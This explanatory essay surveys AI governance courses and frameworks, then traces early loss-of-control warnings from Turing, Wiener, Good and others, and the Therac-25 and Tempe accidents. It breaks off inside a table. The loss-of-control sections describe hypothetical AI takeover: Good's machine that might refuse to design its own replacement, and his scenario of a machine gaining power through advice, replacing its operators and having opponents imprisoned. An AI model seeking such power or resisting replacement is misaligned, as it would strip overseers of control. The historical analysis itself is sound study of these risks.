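# AI Failures, Early Warnings and the Origins of AI Governance Frameworks

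## What AI governance courses teach, and the terms needed to trace its origins

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, official guidance and company policies that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. A governance framework is any formal set of such rules, whether or not a court can enforce it. Nearly all the frameworks now in use date from 2019 or later, but the worries behind them are much older. The mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control, and by the mid-1980s patients had died from faulty treatment software. To trace how such warnings and failures contributed to today's rules, this section starts with what students of AI governance now learn.

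### Two kinds of course

Many people who handle AI inside companies study for the AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP), awarded by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for data-protection staff. According to the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), candidates take a single three-hour exam with 100 multiple-choice questions, after at least 30 hours of study. The current syllabus, version 2.1, took effect in February 2026. Its four parts cover the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the development of AI systems, and their deployment and use. The frameworks it covers are the OECD principles, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, ISO standards 22989, 42001 and 42005, the EU AI Act, and South Korea's AI law. The tone is practical; the correct answer to one sample question is that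 the main purpose of an AI impact assessment is to understand a system's potential benefits and harms.

The certificate's emphasis reflects who made it. The IAPP relied on volunteers from privacy, law, ethics and academia to draw up the first syllabus, and IBM staff commented on the drafts. Brenda Leong, who edited the training curriculum, argued that privacy professionals were already taking the lead on AI in their organisations, and that the risks of AI models overlap enough with data-protection risks to make privacy work a sensible start. The syllabus's law section still opens with existing privacy law and covers AI-specific laws later. The IAPP's *The AIGP Body of Knowledge* (2025), the previous version, explains that the editors picked frameworks "that have been globally accepted or serve as the foundation for new releases." Students taught from that selection learn which frameworks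 are in use, but not necessarily why they were written.

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free courses on AI safety, offers a quite different course under a similar name. *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours over six units and covers the most capable AI models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. BlueDot tells applicants that it is not a course on corporate compliance. Its predecessor, the *AI Governance Course*, was last updated in April 2025, and its stated aim was to help students understand how to "reduce extreme risks."

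The outline of the newer course appears alongside its final unit, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*. The course begins with how to judge claims about AI, including the system cards in which developers report their own tests of a model. It then covers races between developers, the concentration of power, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems speed up the building of better ones. Students then debate whether anyone should slow frontier development, and if so, who. No unit title mentions NIST, ISO or the OECD. In the May 2026 outline, several of the debates, including one on the prospects for international governance, were still labelled "work in progress", which suggests that this material is much less settled than a list of published standards.

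Some courses mix the two. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Governance, Safety, and Risk Assessment for Policy Makers* starts its policy history in 2017 and covers the OECD and NIST texts. It also covers the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers agreed on at a conference in California in January 2017 and which include warnings about AI far more capable than people. So the division depends partly on the audience. A compliance officer at a bank, for example, needs to know what the bank must do about its loan software this year and has little use for a theory of the intelligence explosion.

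### The main frameworks as of December 2026

The oldest framework on the AIGP syllabus is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Its members adopted them in May 2019 as a recommendation, which is politically but not legally binding, and revised them in May 2024. Five principles are for those who build and run AI: it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations are for governments, such as investing in research. The principles are too general to settle a hard case. Their vocabulary has had more influence, because other drafters borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system.

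NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was one borrower. Congress had ordered a risk framework in a law of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. For NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the drafters adapted the definition from the OECD and from ISO 22989: an AI system is an engineered or machine-based system that, for given objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. They made the framework voluntary and arranged the work under four functions. Suppose that a bank wants a model to screen loan applications:

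- **Govern:** the bank decides who answers for the model and how much risk it will accept. This function runs through all the others.
- **Map:** staff write down what the model is for, where its data come from and whom it could hurt.
- **Measure:** they test it, for accuracy and also for unequal treatment of different groups.
- **Manage:** they decide whether to use it and with what safeguards, then keep watching it and respond when something goes wrong.

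The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, but not quite optional in practice. Training Camp, a company that sells preparation for the AIGP exam, reports that federal contracts increasingly cite the framework. The consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts acknowledges in its *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, but recommends it to banks and insurers as a single programme that can meet several regulators' expectations at once.

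NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST has not yet released version 2.0. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure. The consultancy was still using version 1.0 when it reviewed its guide in October 2026.

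Newer NIST documents also use a new name for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, as the lawyer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*, so SI in an agency document covers the same systems as AI in a statute. Some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Writers on AI risk, however, have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human. In October 2026 NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with "SI agents", which gHale (2026) summarised in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. By "SI agents" they meant AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions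 with software tools to reach a goal, with little human direction.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the standards on the syllabus. ISO 22989 (2022) defines terms, and ISO 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments. The central standard, ISO 42001 (December 2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, which in ISO's usage is a routine that an organisation imposes on itself. Its leaders write an AI policy and assign responsibilities, staff assess risks and choose controls, internal auditors check whether people follow them, and the leaders review the results and correct what failed. The standard is voluntary, but unlike the NIST framework it has a formal process for certification by outside auditors. The certificate covers the organisation's routine and does not guarantee that any particular product is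 safe, though a buyer can easily assume it does. ISO normally reviews a standard five years after publication, which would be 2028 for ISO 42001.

Only two frameworks on the syllabus are laws. The larger is the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Training Camp puts its maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission describes four levels of risk:

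- **Unacceptable:** the Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases.
- **High:** a high-risk system is one in a listed sensitive use or a regulated product, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in surgery. Its provider must meet requirements before anyone sells or uses it: assess the risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and documentation, and make human oversight possible.
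- **Transparency:** people should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must make AI-generated content identifiable.
- **Minimal:** most systems, spam filters for example, carry no new duties.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and developers build them into many products. Providers of the most capable or most widely used models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from these providers, evaluate their models and fine them.

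The high-risk rules, which take up much of the Act, do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the lawmakers blamed late technical standards and late preparations in the member states, which had made compliance harder than they expected. They also weakened the Act's one duty about teaching. Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but they must take measures to support it.

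Critics saw the delay as deregulation. When the Commission first proposed it, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, warned that someone could lose a loan because of a biased model and never know it (Euronews, 2025). This concern is compatible with the case for delay. A company cannot easily show that it meets a requirement before the standard that defines it is finished, but the borrower still waits sixteen months longer for the Act's safeguards. Until then, the borrower can rely only on older data protection and discrimination laws.

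South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the AI industry with duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with such a system or with generative AI. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties. The law has no list of banned practices. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

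Governments and standards bodies wrote all of these. The largest AI developers have also written their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

### Incidents, hazards and the link from failure to rule

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that luck or a safeguard stopped from becoming an incident. For example, if driver-assistance software cannot reliably recognise a lorry crossing the road, that flaw is a hazard from the day the car goes on sale. If the software drives towards a lorry and the driver looks up and brakes in time, that is a near miss. In Florida in May 2016, neither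 Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver, Joshua Brown, reacted to a lorry trailer across the highway, and the crash that killed him was an incident.

Legal definitions differ on borderline cases, and some officials use broader ones. In its November bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST counted cyberattacks on AI systems along with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

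It is harder to establish that a failure led to a rule. A documented link is one that the rule's own drafters or sponsors stated. The newest ban in the EU AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026, is a clear example. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the lawmakers wrote that the spread of "nudification" apps had created "an urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition." They named no particular product, so crediting the ban to one scandal requires further evidence, such as a legislator's speech.

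An inferred link rests only on timing and matching content. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. Three months later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would classify systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. The timing and content match closely, but the Act's preamble does not mention the Dutch case, so judging by the law's text alone, the link is inferred.

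Publication dates can also mislead readers about what prompted a report. NIST published its report on incident management in November 2026, but the report records a workshop held on 14 May, and the agency gives the July 2025 Action Plan as its motive. A reader going by the publication date alone might suppose that a failure in the summer of 2026 had prompted it.

"AI failure" here includes failures of simple automated rules when those failures shaped AI policy. The usual example is Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, a government computer system averaged welfare recipients' yearly income across fortnights and demanded money back from those whose own fortnightly reports did not match. Some people object to counting Robodebt as an AI failure because the system only did arithmetic and did not learn or predict anything. EU lawmakers made a similar distinction when they wrote in the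 AI Act's preamble that the definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Counting Robodebt also makes the record of harm from AI look longer than it is, and it can suggest the wrong remedy, because testing a model for bias would not have made the calculation lawful.

The objection is a good reason to state plainly what the software did in each case, but a weaker reason to leave the cases out. Policymakers drew on them when they wrote rules for AI. People who receive an automated debt notice also face much the same trouble whether a neural network or a spreadsheet formula produced it. They cannot see how the decision was made, and they struggle to find an official who can reverse it.

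### Timeline

Warnings and failures fill the early rows of this table, and every framework falls in the last eight years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing warns in a lecture that machines may eventually take control |
| 1985–1987 | The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gives six patients massive overdoses |
| March 2018 | An Uber test car in self-driving mode kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona |
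| May 2019 | OECD members adopt the AI principles |
| January 2021 | The Dutch government resigns over the childcare-benefits scandal |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | NIST releases version 1.0 of its risk management framework |
| December 2023 | ISO and the IEC publish ISO 42001 |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
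| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus postpones the EU's high-risk rules |
| August 2026 | The EU's AI Office gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | The EU's rules for listed high-risk uses are due to apply |

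## Loss of control: the first warnings and the replies to them, 1951 to 2009

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, who cannot readily correct or stop the systems. The fear is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that people were building their own successors and ought to destroy every machine. Between 1951 and 1965, three mathematicians, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, turned the fear into arguments. Their arguments differ, so an objection that defeats one may not affect another.

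### Turing: machines that outgrow people

Turing gave the shortest of these warnings in a 1951 lecture. He supposed that machines could think, and expected them to improve because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that they would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

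The last step is weak because clever people do not automatically govern less clever ones. To take control, a machine would need some means of influence, such as money, weapons or people willing to follow its advice, and Turing did not explain how it would get one. In another talk that year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he did not examine whether this would work. He thought that even then people would "feel greatly humbled" as a species, a worry about human pride that turning off the power would not address.

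### Wiener: fast machines with badly stated purposes

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he examined the loss of control over machines in a Chicago lecture on the dangers of automation, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May.

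Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and continues with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them. The programmers had written the rule for adjusting the weights but had not chosen the weights themselves, so the resulting play could surprise them.

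Wiener's next premise was that machines may act too fast for people to control. People may be able to understand what any machine is doing, given time, but the understanding is useless if it comes after the machine has finished, just as a driver's reaction is useless once the car has hit the wall. For the same reason, Wiener did not trust the off switch, because an operator must know that something is going wrong to use it in time. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the nerves carry no information about where the limbs are.

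The remaining premise is that a machine pursues its purpose exactly as stated. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine must learn strategy from war games, since nobody can give it practice in real nuclear war. If the scoring rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore concludes that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

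Wiener's argument does not require the machine to have a will, be conscious, or be cleverer than a person. He thought the brain was far better than any machine at the higher levels of logic and expected it to keep some advantage for a long time. The bottle factory is a poor illustration, because even a careless owner would check the warehouse within six months. The military case fits the premises much better, because a launch takes minutes and nobody can undo it. People could test such machines first, slow them down, or keep irreversible decisions for themselves. These precautions do not count against the argument, since his conclusion recommends them, but one could object that he did not spell them out.

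His second argument fits badly with the first. He wrote that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, that nobody can be completely both, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. The comparison reintroduces the rebellious servant, which the bottle factory example did not need, and it left him open to an effective reply.

### Samuel's reply

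The reply came four months later, also in *Science*, from Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel had written IBM's checkers program, so he was the programmer whose machine had supposedly escaped his control. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his argument, which makes four claims:

1. A machine is "not a genie". It does not work by magic and has no will, and apart from an occasional malfunction nothing comes out of it that has not gone in.
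2. The intentions that a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by rules that the programmer also specified.
3. The machine cannot do any of this until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
4. Anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

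Samuel's answer is strong against the comparison with slaves, because a checkers program does not resent its programmer. If loss of control required a machine to form hostile purposes on its own, he had given his readers a good reason to stop worrying about the computers of 1960.

None of the four claims refutes Wiener's bottle factory example. The factory's program has no will, does not malfunction, and ruins the owner by following instructions. Wiener used the old stories of genies and enchanted brooms because the magic in them carries out requests literally, not because he thought computers were magical. Samuel's second claim even describes how the harm would come about. A program told to maximise output could derive from its instructions the subsidiary aim of keeping the line running. Nobody wrote down or wanted that aim, but in Samuel's sense it still comes from the programmer.

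Much of the dispute depends on what "put in" means. A program's output follows from its rules and data, but the programmer need not foresee it, just as someone who knows the axioms of geometry does not know all the theorems. Two years later, the statistician I. J. Good made a similar point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), observing that the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do had "begun to wear thin". Some programs had found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle and its mirror image as two triangles and showing that they match.

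The fourth claim is the least convincing because many scientists would accept its second option. Someone who thinks the brain is a kind of machine can agree with Samuel about computers and still deny that this makes them safe.

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an older essay by Wiener, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, judged the fears largely unjustified, and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings." Yet in the same comments he endorsed Wiener's 1952 remark that machines endanger people only by embodying human stupidities and shortcomings. A factory owner who asks for as many bottles as possible has made that sort of mistake. The two men seem to have disagreed more about whom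 to blame and how much to worry than about how machines behave.

### Good: the intelligence explosion

Good had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, as Turing had, and he wrote about very intelligent machines with more hope than fear. He opened his best-known paper with the claim that human survival depends on building one early (Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). The argument that follows, which the philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, later took as the starting point for his own analysis, has five steps:

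1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and therefore better machines than itself, since people designed it.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
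5. So the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth requires a further assumption about how large the improvements are. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and that each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but the total gain never passes 20 points. If each improvement is instead at least as large as the last, ability grows without limit. The length of each round also matters, since a new design may need new factories and long experiments. Good's premises are consistent with either case, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

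Good had considered the possibility of a limit three years earlier, in the 1962 essay. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", much as a company can grow too large to run, but he still thought it "odds on" that there was no limit. The volume's editor was less sure, and added a note that some scientific problems might stay hard even for a very good artificial intelligence.

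In the essay, Good also anticipated the objection, which Samuel raised, that machines lack a will. One form of it is that a machine cannot have motives because it feels no pleasure or pain. Good answered that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings after all. The first answer is enough for his purpose, because a missile without desires is just as dangerous to the people in its path. He also foresaw a more awkward problem, that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Eventually he wanted only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

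Whether an explosion would be dangerous depends on the proviso in the fifth step. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. This complaint is fair to the famous passage but not to Good's other writing. According to lukeprog, Good had written as early as 1959 that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he returned to Turing's power switch. He argued that a machine could recommend who its operators should be and that they be paid well. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed or even imprisoned. At each stage somebody has to accept the machine's advice, so a firm rule that people alone appoint the operators would block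 the early stages. But the story does add an explanation missing from Turing's lecture, that a machine could gain power in the world because people find its advice useful.

Good also gave dates, which weakened his case. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 he based his case on the stakes, arguing that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the effects would be so enormous that discussion should begin. He proposed an association to hold that discussion and hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

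### The Lake Como conference, 1972

Donald Michie, one of Good's closest friends from Bletchley Park, was already planning something of the kind. He directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, and in June 1972 he brought a small group to the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, at the Rockefeller Foundation's expense. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives. Nine of the ten men on the list came from AI research or the computer industry. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland and attended as a "lay assessor". The villa's director remarked that the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

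Michie circulated Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines beforehand, along with an essay by Joseph Weizenbaum, who later became the field's best-known internal critic. He gave everyone the same questionnaire on the first and last days. It asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

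The group listed risks that are still relevant, including loss of control because people could not understand complex systems, and loss of freedom as machines took over decisions. The participants also worried about governments using computers for surveillance and persuasion, about help for "political megalomaniacs", and about "cut-throat" international competition in AI. They discussed remedies, including state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs.

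John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, said that it was "too early to speculate". The closing joint statement acknowledged increasingly important social consequences, but its signatories held that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they committed to no further work.

Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and offers two explanations for it. The first is funding. The mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a review of British AI research, published in 1973, that recommended moving funds away from "building robots" and was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie knew to expect this. In April 1971 he had planned a conference entirely about threats, titled "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time the group met, the title referred to "social implications" and the agenda included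 benefits. The second explanation is faith in the technology. McCarthy planned to tell the meeting that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better", which made waiting look sensible.

The second explanation is better supported because it rests on McCarthy's own words. The case about money rests mostly on timing, and Powell writes only that the Lighthill report "might have" influenced Michie's priorities. Lighthill threatened AI budgets because he thought the field had delivered too little, and if he was right, it was early to plan for machines as intelligent as people. A researcher could hold that view honestly and also profit from it. McCarthy's position is harder to defend, because he thought it too early to speculate about harm but speculated confidently about benefits.

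Michie kept trying. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support for it. He planned a second conference, on the Greek island of Spetsai, for 1974, then 1975, then 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed a course for Edinburgh undergraduates.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

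In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. The panel was to distinguish between the "myths and potential realities" in public anxiety about AI, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines or whether policies should constrain autonomous systems. It met at Asilomar in California, modeled on the 1975 meeting there where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA.

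The panel's co-chairs reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control (Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Some members thought that laypeople had created the sense of urgency, and pointed to a popular book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", another name for the explosion. According to the New York Times report *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the researchers also discounted the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. That idea is much easier to dismiss than Good's argument, which is about deliberate design.

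About five years later Selman, one of the panel's co-chairs, looked back on it in the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled a general feeling that the subject deserved careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside AI, he noted, and seemed alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. This may well describe the warnings of 2009, but it leaves out the earlier ones by Good, who had written about machine learning for IBM, and Michie, who ran an AI department. By the time of the talk many researchers had changed their minds, mainly, Selman said, because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". The public disputes after 2014 followed this change of opinion.

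### Whether the warnings were ignored

People heard the early warnings, answered some of them and put off the rest. Wiener published in one of the world's leading scientific journals, and newspapers presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, with Arthur Samuel of IBM as the expert who disagreed (Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*). In October 1964 *Fortune* ran a long feature, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which opened with Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice. Leading researchers discussed take-over at Lake Como and reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion at Asilomar. But the warnings had no practical result, and neither meeting ended in rules that developers had to follow.

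Some of the reasons for deferring these concerns were sound. The machines were weak. In 1960 the learning programs played chess at an amateur level and were clumsy at finishing a won game of checkers. By the mid-1960s a critic could point to stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. The automatic factory Wiener had expected was still incomplete in 1981. Samuel explained that few people in the early 1950s had understood how much even menial factory work depends on vision. The forecasts had also failed, and the people who doubted Good's dates were right.

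The sceptics concluded too much from weak machines and missed dates. These count against an early intelligence explosion, but they do not show that one will never happen. They hardly affect Wiener's argument, which, unlike Good's and Turing's, does not depend on machines becoming intelligent. It requires only a fast machine and a careless instruction, and Wiener thought the military was probably already using simpler automatic systems.

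There is also some evidence of self-interest, though it is weaker. IBM had a commercial interest in keeping people calm. Before Samuel demonstrated his checkers program, the company's president predicted that it would raise the share price by 15 points, and it did (Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*). But Samuel still held the same opinion in 1981, when he was writing from Stanford and had no product to protect. Michie's funding troubles may explain why his agenda softened, though he pursued the subject longer than anyone else at the villa. The AAAI panel's proposal to reassure the public served its field's reputation and went further than the evidence of weak machines justified. Still, many researchers changed their minds within about five years when machine perception improved, which suggests that the weakness of the machines had been a real reason for them and not an excuse.

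## Unsafe automation: from radiation machines to driverless cars

Machines of the kind Wiener warned about were in hospitals by the 1980s and on public roads by the 2010s, and some of them killed people. Engineers who study these accidents treat safety as a property of the whole system, meaning the software, the hardware around it, the people who run it and the organisations that build and inspect it. A fuse that blows in time can keep a software bug from hurting anyone. People can also die when a program works exactly as designed, if its designers overlooked an everyday situation.

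The other idea is automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it closely. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for the rare failure. People are bad at that job, and it gives them little practice for taking over when they must.

### The Therac-25

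Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, sold the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer. In electron mode, the machine treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that converted it into X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was set for electrons, the patient would get a massive overdose.

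The previous model, the Therac-20, had interlocks against this: circuits and mechanical parts that stopped the beam whatever the computer did. Leveson and Turner established from lawsuits and regulators' files, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), that AECL left many of these interlocks out of the new machine and relied on software checks instead. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from older models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

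Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses. The best understood cases happened in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986, an operator there typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The software stored her choice in two parts, one for the routine that set the beam and one for the routine that set the turntable. Leveson and Turner traced the fault through the code:

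1. The operator reached the end of the form, and the software marked the data entry as complete.
2. The beam routine read "X-ray" and began to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator corrected the mode during those seconds. The beam routine did not check again and kept the X-ray settings.
4. The turntable routine did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
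5. No part of the program compared the two settings, so the screen showed "beam ready".

The fault appeared only when someone edited the treatment settings quickly, as experienced operators do. During one treatment, the machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescription. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key to proceed, and he received a second dose as he was getting up to find help. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. He died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same sequence at the same hospital gave another man a fatal overdose.

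The operator's response was ordinary. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all of them harmless. The Therac-25 stopped constantly, and its operators had learned that the stops did not matter. As a result, they were no longer much of a safeguard, an effect similar to that of complacency about a reliable machine.

AECL repeatedly denied that an overdose was possible. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire in electron mode without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, the engineers suspected a faulty switch. They could not reproduce the failure, but they redesigned the switch anyway and announced that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Staff in Yakima, Washington, trusted that figure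 when one of their patients developed burns. AECL told them in a letter that the machine could not have caused the burns and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the Hamilton accident.

AECL's engineers ran tests, but the fault depended on typing speed and was hard to find. They wrongly treated their failure to reproduce an overdose as proof that none had happened. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, reproduced the fault with the operator's help, and AECL's engineer could not until Hager told him to type faster.

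The software error that killed patients on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because of the Therac-20's interlocks. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew on his Therac-20 whenever new students began to use it. Their clumsy editing was triggering the error, but the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators responded to the accidents by telling hospitals not to use the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and AECL then added hardware safeguards. The link between the accidents and this response is documented. In 1990, Congress set a broader rule requiring hospitals to report injuries from medical devices. Until then, only manufacturers and importers had to report, and government auditors estimated that regulators heard of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.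 The 1990 law closely fits the Therac-25 case, but Leveson and Turner do not report that its sponsors cited the accidents, so on this evidence the link is inferred.

The story of the Therac-25 is more widely known than its engineering lesson. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that even where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

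Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because coding errors played a part. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit some situation. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, involved such an omission.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo test car with Uber's experimental driving system approached at about 44 mph with one operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

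| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
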